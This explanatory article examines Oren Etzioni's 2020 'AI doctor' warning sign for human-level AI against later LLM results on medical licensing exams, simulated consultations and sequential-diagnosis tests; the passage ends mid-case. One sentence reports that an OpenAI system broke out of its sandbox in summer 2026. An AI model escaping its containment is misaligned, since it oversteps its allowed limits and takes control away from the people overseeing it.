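# Etzioni's "AI doctor" warning sign and the medical results of large language models

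## What Etzioni proposed and what his AI doctor would have to do

The "AI doctor" is one of four warning signs that the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed in 2020 for the approach of human-level AI, meaning AI with a person's general abilities rather than skill at single tasks. Etzioni, a professor at the University of Washington, was then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle. His essay, "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization", appeared in *MIT Technology Review* that February. He called the signs canaries, after the birds that coal miners took underground as an early warning of bad air. A canary falls when AI achieves what the sign describes.

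In early 2020 no program came close to doing a doctor's work. Since then large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from a very large amount of text to predict and produce language, have passed the written exams that doctors take. This raises the question of whether Etzioni's warning sign has appeared. In Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), an interview by John Etchemendy, co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, Etzioni explained how GPT-3, the best-known LLM of that year, works. The model uses the words so far to compute how likely the next word is to be "architecture", "elephant" or "the". Repeating this step produces fluent text. Etzioni doubted that this amounted to understanding, and thought GPT-3 could not grasp a single sentence as richly as a ten-year-old does.

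### What Etzioni counted as a canary

The essay is part of a longer dispute about the dangers of AI. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that AI far more capable than people could threaten humanity's existence. Etzioni thought such fears overblown. In 2016 the main American association of AI researchers asked 193 of its fellows, on his behalf, when they expected superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 67% expected it someday, but in more than 25 years. A reply, MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that Etzioni had not engaged with the reasoning that made Bostrom's book influential.

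Etzioni told Stanford HAI that he proposed the canaries because he was tired of the speculative back and forth and wanted something empirical. The canaries are events that would show, if they happened, that AI was much closer than people thought. Unless they happened, he would keep treating the danger as hypothetical and decades, maybe centuries, away.

Etzioni did not count victories at games as warning signs. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, he credited DeepMind's engineers, who had framed the problem and designed the solution, leaving the machine to run the algorithm. He compared machine learning in general to baby penguins, which eat fish but do not catch any. He argued that people choose the problem, decide how to represent it and collect the data, and the machine does only the "last mile" of finding statistical patterns.

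He also left off the full Turing test, which a program passes if a person talking with it cannot tell it from a human. A program that passed would already have human-level intelligence, he reasoned, so the result would come too late to serve as a warning. Etchemendy disagreed because programs had done well at the test by dodging questions and misleading the person. Etzioni accepted that this was true of the test as people had run it, but said he had meant a careful and comprehensive version. His version would begin with the full SAT, the American college admission test, including essays, before moving on to chat about films and the weather.

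In the essay, Etzioni proposes three canaries besides the AI doctor. One is AI that formulates its own learning problems, choosing what to learn and gathering and labelling the data. Another is a self-driving car that drives as well as a person. The third is a voice assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa, that can hold a substantive dialogue on a rich topic.

### The AI doctor passage

Etzioni describes the AI doctor in six sentences, which Genetic Literacy Project's *Why AI doctors could signal the arrival of superintelligent robots* (2020) reproduces in full. He first concedes that AI can already read medical images with superhuman accuracy, but calls this "only a narrow slice of a human doctor's job". So an AI that beats doctors at one medical task, even by a wide margin, does not count as his warning sign. The passage is clearest on this point, and it means that the results behind many headlines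 do not qualify.

The system would have to "interview patients, consider complications, consult other doctors, and more". Interviewing means getting the facts from someone who may not know which facts matter. "Consider complications" is vaguer. It could mean foreseeing how a disease or treatment might go wrong, or coping with a patient who has several illnesses at once, and a working doctor does both. Consulting other doctors means knowing when one's own judgement is not enough and using someone else's. The words "and more" leave the list open, so a system that did only these three things would not clearly qualify.

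Etzioni chose these tasks because they require "understanding people, language, and medicine", which are all mental abilities. He does not mention surgery, feeling an abdomen or any other manual task. His phrase "and more" could include physical examination, but a system that worked by text, voice and camera and left the hands-on work to a nurse would seem to fit the spirit of the passage.

The system need not pass for human. Etzioni includes this condition to separate the canary from the Turing test, but it also means that a trial is still good evidence if patients know they are talking to a machine. The condition also avoids Etchemendy's complaint about programs that win by misleading people, at least when the deception is pretending to be a person.

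The main requirement is in the last sentence. The system must roughly match the "abilities" of human doctors, and do so "across a wide range of tasks and unanticipated circumstances". Because it only has to approximate those abilities, an AI doctor could be somewhat worse than a good physician and still count. But handling such a wide range of tasks, and circumstances nobody foresaw, is a considerable demand. Etzioni had the same worry about self-driving cars, which he said could fail catastrophically in atypical situations, such as a person in a wheelchair crossing the street.

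### Three standards

Etzioni sets no score and names no test for his AI doctor. He does not say whether the comparison is with an average family doctor or a leading specialist, or how many tasks make a wide range. He also sets no legal condition, such as a licence to practise. Two people could agree about every result in medical AI and still disagree about whether the warning sign has appeared, because they are using different standards. There are three natural ways to define the standard.

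On the exam standard, the canary falls when AI passes doctors' written exams, such as the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), the series that doctors must pass to practise in the US. The standard is appealing because society already uses these exams to decide who may become a doctor and a score is hard to dispute, but the passage gives it little support. Written exams don't involve interviewing patients or consulting colleagues. If reading scans is a narrow slice of the job, answering questions about written cases seems to be another slice, though a wider one. Etzioni's objection to game victories also applies, because whoever writes an exam question has already picked out the relevant findings and decided what the problem is, which is a large part of what a doctor does with a new patient.

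Under the consultation standard, the warning sign is met when AI can interview, diagnose and plan care as well as doctors under test conditions, for example with actors playing patients. This standard fits the listed tasks much better, and it also fits the word "abilities", since abilities can be demonstrated in a test. It is less clear that it fits "unanticipated circumstances", because whoever designed the test cases anticipated them. A defender could answer that the cases only have to be new to the system and its makers. That seems fair for an unfamiliar disease, but less convincing for a patient who leaves halfway through, lies, or turns out to have come about something else.

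Under the practice standard, the warning sign appears when AI does a doctor's range of work with real patients, including unforeseen cases. This standard matches Etzioni's last sentence most closely, but its weakness is that whether AI meets it can depend on law and business as well as ability. A system might have all the abilities and no permission to use them. *New article from Oren Etzioni* (Englander, 2020), a summary written for the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this possibility for both self-driving cars and AI doctors. A regulator can also let a program prescribe a few drugs long before it could do the rest of a doctor's job.

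Etzioni wanted limited versions of self-driving cars on the road as soon as they reduced accidents, but he would count the canary as fallen only when cars reached human-level driving. He thus separated deployment from the canary. The same distinction in medicine means that permission to treat patients is neither necessary nor sufficient for the AI doctor canary to fall. Work with real patients matters because it is the best evidence about the AI's abilities. The practice standard is therefore the best reading of the essay. The consultation standard is weaker but defensible, and the exam standard is hard to reconcile with what Etzioni wrote.

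### His other statements

An earlier interview, Xconomy's *Etzioni on A.I. Hype, Reality, Lifesaving Potential, and More* (2017), gives the exam standard some support. Asked which achievements would suggest that general AI was getting closer, Etzioni named a more sophisticated understanding of language and added that good results on standardized tests would be "another canary in the coal mine". He had school tests in mind. His institute was giving them to its programs Aristo and Euclid and comparing the programs with the average fourth or eighth grader. Based on this remark, a reader could reasonably count an LLM's high score on a medical licensing exam as one of Etzioni's canaries.

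But it would be a different canary. In the same interview, he said that AI had reached or was approaching superhuman performance on narrow tasks like classifying skin and X-ray images, but that "we've still got a very long way to go" before AI systems replace doctors. So he was already distinguishing test results from the doctor's job in 2017, and he left standardized tests out of his 2020 list.

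In October 2020, eight months after the essay, Etzioni told Stanford HAI that the four canaries, including the AI doctor, "haven't yet fallen". He also said he would not want to rely on GPT-3 to take the SAT, because it made huge errors. At the end of 2023, in GeekWire's *NY Times vs. Microsoft, plus Oren Etzioni on AI in 2023*, he called the year's progress "a wake-up call" and said he did not think anyone in the field had anticipated how quickly and dramatically it would come with ChatGPT. The admission is notable because his argument depends on having time, though it bears more on the dialogue canary than on the medical one.

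At an event in early 2026 that GeekWire reported on, Etzioni said that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user instead of just answering, have a "jagged edge". An agent might save him an hour and a half on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one. "We haven't achieved artificial reliability," he said, and he thought it was still some way off. He was talking about office software, not medicine. But a doctor who handles one patient well and the next, nearly identical patient badly does not approximate the abilities of human doctors, so anyone who accepts his description of agents in general would have trouble saying that AI has met the practice standard.

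At the same event, Etzioni called agents "still tools" in response to the claim by Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, that a new digital species was being born. He had taken a similar view in Technology Policy Institute's *AI* (2023), the record of a panel discussion, where he classed generative AI with calculators, though as far less predictable, and denied that it would become a being with a will of its own. This view doesn't settle anything about his AI doctor warning sign, which a tool without a will would meet if it could do everything a doctor does.

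Etzioni has made no known statement since October 2020 on whether the AI doctor warning sign has appeared, though he still writes about AI risk. In October 2026, he wrote in *Etzioni on AI* about his debate with the MIT professor Max Tegmark (Etzioni, 2026). That summer, an OpenAI system had broken out of its sandbox, a closed test environment, and the two disagreed over whether this was a case of rogue AI or human error.

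### Would there be enough time?

The canaries matter because of the argument Etzioni builds on them, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Human-level AI is very unlikely to arrive soon. In 2020 Etzioni put even the versatility of a five-year-old decades away.
2. Before it arrives, canaries will fall.
3. When one falls, there will be "ample time" to design off-switches and to decide which red lines AI must not cross.
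4. So until one falls, worry about AI taking over is premature, and it distracts from present problems such as jobs and biased software.

He writes of "a canary" in the singular when he discusses the time for preparation, so the fall of one should be enough to start preparing. The AI doctor canary therefore matters even if the other three are alive. He also says that his list is only illustrative, which weakens the second premise, because human-level AI might then arrive without any of the four falling first.

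Most of the criticism has been of the third premise. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later became known for the AI 2027 scenario, objected in 2020 that it conflicts with the rest of the essay. He argued that if the canaries are signs that human-level AI is near, their collapse cannot also leave plenty of time. He applied this to the AI doctor in particular. Because a doctor has to combine many different skills, he agreed that AI was far from becoming one, and he expected human-level AI to follow soon after it did. He therefore wanted preparation to begin earlier, because making advanced AI safe might take many years and would require much more than off-switches. He compared this to public health, where the agencies that fight pandemics should be funded before there is a local outbreak.

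Englander also concluded from Etzioni's own premises that people should worry a lot sooner if the time after a canary's fall is not ample. A commenter on the same forum asked how sure Etzioni could be that it would be ample. For the risk to be negligible, ample time has to be close to certain. If, for illustration, human-level AI has a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years and the warning has a one-in-three chance of coming too late to act on, the chance of facing human-level AI unprepared is about 3%. Most people would not ignore a risk of that size in any other setting.

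Etzioni likened arguments from small chances to Pascal's wager, which holds that one should believe in God because an eternity in hell is infinitely bad, however unlikely. He said such reasoning can justify just about anything. This is a good reply when the probability is one in a trillion, but it does not work when the probability is a few per cent, because people buy insurance against risks of that size.

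His premise still has some merit, though. He told Stanford HAI about earlier false alarms, beginning with the Logic Theorist, a 1950s program that proved theorems in mathematical logic and that people took as a sign that human-level intelligence was near. A demanding warning sign guards against that kind of mistake but appears later, and the three standards differ in how they balance the two. An exam pass comes early and may mean little, while AI that practises medicine as broadly as a doctor would mean a great deal but might leave few years to prepare.

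### Whether an AI doctor makes a good canary

Etzioni chose his canaries by judgement. A year later, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) cited his essay in *Artificial Canaries* and proposed a method for choosing canaries. Experts list milestones on the way to an important event, then map them, drawing an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would allow progress on the second. The canaries are the milestones with many arrows leading out of them, or the bottlenecks that must be passed to reach something important.

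Cremer and Whittlestone tried this on human-level AI, using limitations of machine learning that 25 experts had named in interviews. Their map yielded three candidates. The first was the ability to form abstract representations whose parts the system can separate and recombine. The second was flexible memory, which lets a system store, reuse and revise knowledge. The third was the ability to reason about things it cannot see, such as another person's intentions. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map's arrows themselves and called the result far from definitive.

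Unlike these, an AI doctor would depend on other abilities more than it would lead to them. It would need flexible memory to follow a patient over several years, and it would have to reason about something it cannot see to work out what an anxious patient is leaving unsaid. It is not clear what further abilities doctoring would then unlock. Nor is it a bottleneck, because researchers could presumably reach human-level AI without passing through medicine. The AI doctor is better understood as a symptom, because its appearance would be evidence that several of the underlying abilities were already in place. It could still be a useful warning, but it would come after those abilities had developed.

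An AI doctor would be good evidence of general ability only if nobody could build one by narrower means. If engineers could cover most of medicine with a great deal of specialised training and no general ability, the warning would be false. Etzioni guards against this by requiring the AI doctor to handle unanticipated circumstances, since narrow methods tend to fail on cases their makers did not foresee. Dropping that requirement would make the criterion easier to test, but it would also remove most of the reason to care about the result.

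Whether an AI doctor would come before human-level AI also depends on how human-level AI is defined. Cremer and Whittlestone, who call it high-level machine intelligence, define it by an average adult's performance on the cognitive abilities that economically relevant tasks require. The average adult cannot practise medicine, so AI could conceivably reach that level before there was an AI doctor, and the warning sign would come too late. They also quote a stricter definition from an earlier survey, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Under that definition, an AI doctor cannot come after human-level AI, because practising medicine is one of the tasks.

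They are more cautious than Etzioni about timing. They warn that in some cases reaching a canary could lead to very rapid progress on the milestones after it. Because a missed warning is worse than a false one, they would set a low threshold for what counts as a canary and accept some false alarms. By that reasoning, it was worth taking seriously when a machine passed a medical licensing exam, even though that falls well short of the doctor Etzioni described.

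## Medical exams: what the models scored and what the scores measure

The argument that exam results already meet Etzioni's warning sign has three premises: a doctor's work rests on understanding language and medicine, licensing exams measure that understanding, and LLMs pass those exams easily. If all three are true, LLMs already have the understanding a doctor's work requires, even if none runs a clinic. Hardly anyone states the argument in full, but a loose version is common. In Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, the computer scientist Deborah Raji said that people had based much of their optimism about medical AI on exam results, and that this optimism was now leading them to try the systems on real patients.

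### The exam and the question sets

The USMLE has three steps. Students usually take Step 1, on the basic science of disease, before they begin clinical training. Step 2 comes at the end of medical school and tests diagnosis and the management of patients. Residents, who are doctors working under supervision, must pass Step 3 to practise alone. The pass mark varies from year to year but is about 60% of the multiple-choice questions. Step 3 also has 13 computer simulations in which the candidate manages a case as it develops.

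AI researchers mostly use MedQA, a public set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the USMLE. In an invented example, a 34-year-old woman has lost six kilograms in two months although she is eating more than usual. She feels hot, her hands tremble and her resting pulse is 112. Which blood test is most likely to explain her symptoms: ferritin, thyroid-stimulating hormone, cortisol or vitamin B12? The answer is thyroid-stimulating hormone, because the signs suggest an overactive thyroid. With four options, guessing scores 25% on average.

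### From Med-PaLM to GPT-4

Google's Flan-PaLM was the first LLM to score clearly above 60% on the four-option version of MedQA. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues reported in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (2023) that it scored 67.6%, against 50.3% for the best earlier model. They had Flan-PaLM work through each question 11 times and took the most common answer.

The researchers then asked Flan-PaLM 140 questions of the kind people type into a search engine. Although the model had cleared the usual pass mark on exam-style questions, clinicians who rated these answers without knowing their source judged that only 61.9% agreed with the scientific consensus and that 29.7% could lead to harm.

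To fix this, the team tuned Flan-PaLM on a small number of example answers and called the result Med-PaLM. Agreement with the consensus rose to 92.6%, and potentially harmful answers fell to 5.9%. Answers written by clinicians for comparison scored 92.9% and 5.7%. Such a large improvement from so little tuning suggests that Flan-PaLM already had most of the knowledge but used it badly. However, 18.7% of Med-PaLM's answers contained incorrect or inappropriate material, slightly more than before the tuning, compared with 1.4% of the clinicians' answers. Singhal and colleagues thought that longer answers might leave less out but contain more errors. Only one clinician rated each answer, so the small differences mean little.

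Google announced Med-PaLM 2 in March 2023, about three months after the first results. According to *Exploring Capabilities of Large Language Models such as ChatGPT in Radiation Oncology*, the model scored 85% on licensing-style questions. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* reports that the model, which Google had fine-tuned on medical data, scored 86.5% on MedQA that June.

OpenAI's GPT-4 did about as well without such training. Nori, King and colleagues (2023), in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, tested it on two sets of official USMLE practice material. With five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 86.7% on both. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored 53.6% and 58.8%, just short of a pass. On the Step 3 questions in the smaller set, GPT-4 scored 90.7%.

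The version of GPT-4 tested could not see images, although about one question in seven referred to one. It still answered 70% of those questions correctly in one set and 80% in the other. One question described a man with ten years of heartburn after late or spicy meals and referred to a photograph of his oesophagus. GPT-4 chose the right cause from the history alone. A doctor might well do the same, but these results also mean that a candidate can often answer such questions correctly without looking at the image.

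Nori and colleagues also looked for signs that GPT-4 had memorized the questions by prompting it to reproduce test items and measuring how closely its output matched the originals. On SQuAD 2.0, a well-known public set of reading questions, it produced a near-perfect copy 17% of the time. On the USMLE material, which is behind a paywall, its output never reached a 50% match. This makes memorization unlikely but doesn't rule it out, since a model may have trained on a question that it cannot reproduce.

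GPT-4 was also much better than GPT-3.5 at estimating its own chance of being right. When the models gave an answer a probability of about 96%, GPT-4 was correct 93% of the time and GPT-3.5 was correct 55% of the time. This ability is relevant to Etzioni's requirement that an AI doctor consult colleagues, though Nori and colleagues could measure it only on multiple-choice questions.

They were also cautious about the rest. They had left out the Step 3 simulations and had no access to the live exam. They saw a "large gap" between passing exams and being useful in a clinic, where a fluent answer can hide an invented fact and rewording a request slightly can change the advice.

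### Why the lack of medical training matters

Etzioni had complained that AI systems were "idiots savants", built by hand for one task at a time. GPT-4 does not fit that description. Nobody had specialised it for medicine, yet it beat Flan-PaLM on almost every medical question set that Nori and colleagues tried. Passing an exam is better evidence of broad ability when the system is general than when engineers designed it for that exam.

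Later evidence supports this. *Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) pooled the results of 168 studies and found that LLMs with extra medical training did not do substantially better than general ones of similar size. So medical skill, at least as these studies measured it, seems to come largely with general skill. That makes medical skill a more plausible sign of progress towards human-level AI than Etzioni could have known in 2020.

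It addresses only half of his complaint, because people still prepared each question, even though nobody prepared GPT-4 for medicine in particular. In the thyroid example, the question writer supplies the woman's appetite, pulse and tremor, which a doctor would have to find out, and leaves out everything irrelevant. Singhal and colleagues also say of their own results that multiple-choice questions are easier than clinical work, because experts have compiled the case and chosen it to have a generally preferred answer.

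### Scores in 2026

Models have little room left to improve on MedQA. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports a score of 95.84% for GPT-5, and gains of about 26 points over GPT-4o on the text questions of MedXpertQA, a harder set. In *MedQA* (2026), a ranking by the model-testing company Vals AI, four models scored between 96.3% and 96.6% as of April. OpenAI's o1, by then more than a year old, ranked first. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because almost all of them score so high. It also warns that the questions have been public since 2020, so the models may have trained on them.

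The medical AI company OpenEvidence has announced a perfect score on the USMLE. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski asks whether people would have dismissed the exam as unlike real medicine if the tool had done badly. That is a fair question for anyone who uses the exam standard, because a pass is weak evidence for an AI doctor if people would have dismissed a fail.

### Altered questions and new ones

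To test whether models work out answers or merely recognise them, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked that this was now the right choice, which left 68 questions. Dolan (2025), in *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, describes one of them, in which a newborn has a foot that turns inward. The original answer was "Reassurance", because the condition usually corrects itself.

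All six models did worse on the altered questions, even though the prompt told them to reason step by step.

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

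(The running text of the paper gives different drops for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, but the counts of correct answers in its table support these figures, as does The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*.)

Bedi and colleagues argue that the medicine in each question is the same as before, so a model that reasons its way to the answer should do equally well. They take the drop to show how much of the original score came from matching patterns. But the change also makes the questions harder for people. Someone can pick "Reassurance" as soon as it looks right, but to pick "None of the other answers" they have to be sure that every other option is wrong. Bedi and colleagues did not give the altered questions to doctors, so nobody knows how much doctors' scores would have dropped. It is hard to believe that they would have lost 38 points,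 but they might have lost nine.

The two models whose scores fell least, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were also the only reasoning models tested, meaning models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1's score on the altered questions would still be a comfortable pass. The Decoder pointed out that the study did not include the newest reasoning models of the time, such as GPT-5 Thinking, which might have done better. Nobody appears to have published results from the same test on 2026 models.

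Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested models on new questions. They had six leading models from late 2025 each write 50 difficult questions across the medical specialties, and kept a question only if at least four of the six judged it sound. They found no close match to any of the 300 in the public question sets they searched. The models answered between 85.7% and 91.7% of the questions correctly. On a sample of 90 questions, doctors scored 85.6% and the models as a group scored 94.4%, counting a question as correct if at least three of the six models got it right. The difference was not statistically significant, and the sample was too small to detect a gap of less than about 14 points.

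These results make it unlikely that the high scores come mainly from memorized questions. They are weaker evidence of how models compare with doctors, because the doctors came from only a few specialties while the questions covered many, and because models both wrote and vetted the exam and may have discarded questions that confuse models. The questions also kept the usual format of a prepared case and five options, so the results don't address Bedi's worry about unfamiliar formats.

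### Construct validity

Even a perfect score on new questions would not show whether the exam measures what a doctor needs. Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. They check a depression questionnaire, for example, by comparing its scores with psychiatrists' diagnoses, not just by judging whether its questions sound relevant.

Raji, Roxana Daneshjou and Emily Alsentzer argued against medical exams as tests of language models in a 2025 article in *NEJM AI*. According to Science News's summary, exam questions leave out the complexity of real cases, cannot test different kinds of clinical task, and draw on what physicians know while neglecting what nurses and other staff know. Raji added in the interview that multiple-choice questions do not indicate how well even real doctors perform.

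That last claim is stronger than the argument needs. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, which Raji co-wrote, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) accept that the exams can be a useful proxy when people take them, and note that researchers have studied how USMLE scores relate to later careers. They object that there is no good reason to assume the same is true for LLMs.

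They also tried to check. For each MedQA question whose answer was a drug or a diagnosis, they found ten notes from a large hospital in which a doctor had settled on that same drug or diagnosis. They then tested seven models on both and calculated

α = P(correct on the real case | correct on the MedQA question),

the chance that a model which gets the exam question right also gets a matching real case right. If MedQA were a perfect guide, α would be close to 1. If it were no guide at all, α would equal the model's overall accuracy on the real cases. For GPT-4, α was 0.29 and its overall accuracy was 0.28, so knowing that it had answered the exam question correctly told one almost nothing. Llama 3 scored lower than GPT-4 on MedQA, at 54% against 71%, but higher on the real cases, at 48% against 28%.

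I would not put much weight on the exact numbers, since Alaa and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, which lowers its score for reasons that may have little to do with medical knowledge. Two patients with the same diagnosis can also differ greatly. The real cases came without answer options, which makes them harder for anyone.

Kim and Yoon's pooled results are more favorable to the exams. Across 702 evaluations of 85 models, MedQA scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with what they call clinical performance, where 1 would mean both always rank models in the same order. The correlation was stronger for diagnosis, treatment and medical knowledge, and weaker for talking to patients and managing their care overall. But 66% of these "clinical" evaluations were themselves multiple choice, and some used questions from specialists' exams,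 so the correlation is partly between one exam and another.

BRIDGE, a newer test, uses text from health records, case reports and consultations. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) reports that top models can score about 92 on medical exams, but that the best result on BRIDGE was 44.8%. The tests measure different tasks, so the size of the gap means little without doctors' scores for comparison. It does suggest that a model can score near the maximum on exams and still have a lot of room to improve on clinical text.

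### Why an exam can work for people and fail for models

Society licenses human doctors only partly on the strength of these exams, so dismissing the exams when a machine passes need not be a double standard. By the time residents take Step 3, they have spent years on hospital wards, where they have questioned and examined patients and seen what happened after a wrong decision. The exam doesn't test most of this, and doesn't have to, because medical schools and hospitals have already required it.

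This is also why a score can predict skill in people without measuring it directly. Residents who know the most about thyroid disease have probably also paid attention to the thyroid patients they met, so knowledge and practical skill tend to go together. An LLM can acquire the knowledge from text without meeting a patient, so its score is weak evidence of practical skill. A theory test for drivers is similar. It is a sensible part of licensing people who also take lessons on the road, but passing it would not be a good reason to let a program drive.

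The argument shows only that an exam pass is weak evidence of whether LLMs have the practical skills, not that they lack them. They may have learned a good deal about interviewing patients from written consultations, and simulated consultations can test that.

### The exam standard and the essay

Etzioni asked for a system that understands "people, language, and medicine", and that wording does not support treating a passed medical exam as the warning sign. The exams give good evidence about medicine, some about language and very little about people. If passing were enough, the warning sign would have appeared by 2023, when GPT-4 scored more than 25 points above the pass mark.

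Etzioni also asked for a wide range of tasks. The USMLE covers many diseases, but researchers give it to LLMs as a single task, choosing an answer from a list. A new question may describe a case that is new to the model, but the question writer anticipated that case and included the right answer among the options, so the exam does little to test how a model handles "unanticipated circumstances".

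## Interviewing, diagnosing and planning care under test conditions

Medical schools use the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) to test skills that written exams leave out. Students go from station to station, and at each one they question an actor playing a patient, work out what is wrong and explain what should happen next. Researchers have given AI systems similar tests, usually alongside practising doctors. These tests are the main evidence on the consultation standard, and they cover most of the tasks Etzioni named.

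### Interviewing patients

Google researchers built AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) by training an LLM for medical conversation. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) describes practice interviews in which another AI played the patient, an automated critic commented, and AMIE redid the interview. The researchers then trained AMIE on the improved conversations and repeated the process.

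Researchers compared AMIE with 20 primary care doctors on 159 cases from clinicians in Canada, the United Kingdom and India. For each case, an actor playing the patient had two text chats in random order, one with AMIE and one with a doctor, without knowing which was which. AMIE and the doctor then each listed possible diagnoses, most likely first, and wrote a plan for the patient's care. Three specialists, who also did not know which was which, rated the chats and the written answers.

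*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine* with a table of such studies, reports that AMIE's first diagnosis was right in 78% of cases, compared with 66% for the doctors. The right diagnosis was among AMIE's top three in 90% of cases, compared with 76% for the doctors.

AMIE also got better ratings from the specialists on 30 of 32 scales and from the actors on 25 of 26. The scales covered history-taking, diagnosis, planning, communication and empathy. Tu and colleagues found no significant difference on the other three, all of which matter for safety: avoiding made-up facts, recommending escalation (more urgent or specialised care) when appropriate, and acknowledging mistakes. The last applied in only 46 cases, because it required a mistake that the actor then pointed out.

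To find out why AMIE diagnosed better than the doctors, the researchers had it diagnose from the transcripts of the doctors' interviews. It did about as well as it had with its own interviews, and better than the doctors had done with theirs. So AMIE was about as good as the doctors at getting information from patients, and its advantage came from interpreting what they said. Matching the doctors at interviewing is enough for Etzioni, who asked only that an AI doctor approximate a human one.

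Tu and colleagues name as the study's main limitation that primary care doctors seldom consult by text chat. The transcript experiment largely resolves this concern for diagnosis, because the doctors' chats contained enough information for a better diagnosis than the doctors made. It doesn't resolve the concern for the ratings of empathy and communication. AMIE wrote more words per consultation, and a doctor who types briefly may seem curt to an actor who would have found them kind in person.

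Actors may also be easier to interview than many real patients. In a separate test with only simulated patients, AMIE coped with many different personalities but diagnosed less well when the patient had poor English.

### Complications and follow-up

*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a newer version of AMIE could detect that a treatment was failing and change the plan, which a single consultation cannot show. One part of this version talks to the patient, and the other searches clinical guidelines and writes the plan. The study had 100 cases of three visits each, and between visits the patient's symptoms changed, test results arrived and treatments worked or didn't. Actors again played the patients by text chat, and 21 primary care doctors took the same cases. Both the AI and the doctors could consult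 the guidelines.

Specialists rated the plans after every visit. The table gives the share of cases with a favourable rating, with AMIE's figure first and the doctors' second.

| | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall plan appropriate | 95% / 72% | 96% / 80% | 98% / 81% |
| Treatments appropriate | 87% / 66% | 90% / 62% | 94% / 71% |
| Treatments precise enough | 96% / 62% | 95% / 65% | 95% / 67% |

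AMIE's plans did not get worse as the cases went on. By the third visit, 98% of them were free of significant errors, compared with 89% of the doctors'. The doctors avoided inappropriate tests slightly more often, at 90% to 88%, but that difference could easily be chance. When specialists and actors compared the two on broader qualities, such as how well each adjusted the plan, they typically had no preference in about half of the cases and preferred AMIE in most of the rest.

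Some of AMIE's advantage comes from the design of the test. The researchers wrote the cases to fit published guidelines, gave AMIE a component for searching those guidelines, and had the specialists rate how closely each plan followed them. Guidelines tend to cover one disease at a time, so the results are weaker evidence of how AMIE would handle a patient whose heart medicine is harming her kidneys. The test may also exaggerate the gap in precision, because a doctor who writes "start an antibiotic" on a study form would still have to choose the drug and dose when writing a prescription.

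Neither AMIE nor the doctors did very well on questions about medicines. Liévin and colleagues wrote 600 multiple-choice questions from American and British drug references, and pharmacists checked them. On the harder questions, AMIE scored 57.9% and the doctors 47.8%, even though both could look up the drugs in reference material. AMIE's lead on the easier questions, 73.8% to 67.4%, was not statistically significant.

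NOHARM tests ordinary LLMs on 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that, across 31 models, the recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. The safety of a model's advice correlated only moderately with its scores on tests of medical knowledge.

### Choosing tests step by step

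Doctors also must decide which tests are worth ordering, since each one takes time and money and some are painful or risky. Microsoft researchers designed a test of this skill and a system, MAI-DxO, that takes it. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) described an early version, and newer results appeared in *Science* in October 2026. Reuters reported in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) that MAI-DxO was more than twice as accurate as general physicians.

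The test uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The player, who can be a doctor or an AI, begins with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. An LLM called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals only what the player asks for. If the player orders a test that the published case does not mention, the Gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the player was on the wrong track. Another LLM, the Judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of four or more counts as correct, meaning any remaining error would hardly change the patient's treatment.

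MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one LLM play five doctors. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding. Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best tell those diseases apart. Dr. Challenger argues against the leading diagnosis and looks for findings that don't fit it. Dr. Stewardship opposes expensive tests when cheaper ones would do, and Dr. Checklist makes sure the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent. After a debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests or, if it is confident enough, gives its diagnosis.

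The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) retells a case from the *Science* paper that shows what this can achieve. For months, a patient had been falling repeatedly and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 working alone focused on nerve disorders and ordered a series of tests. It concluded that several factors were responsible and missed the actual cause.

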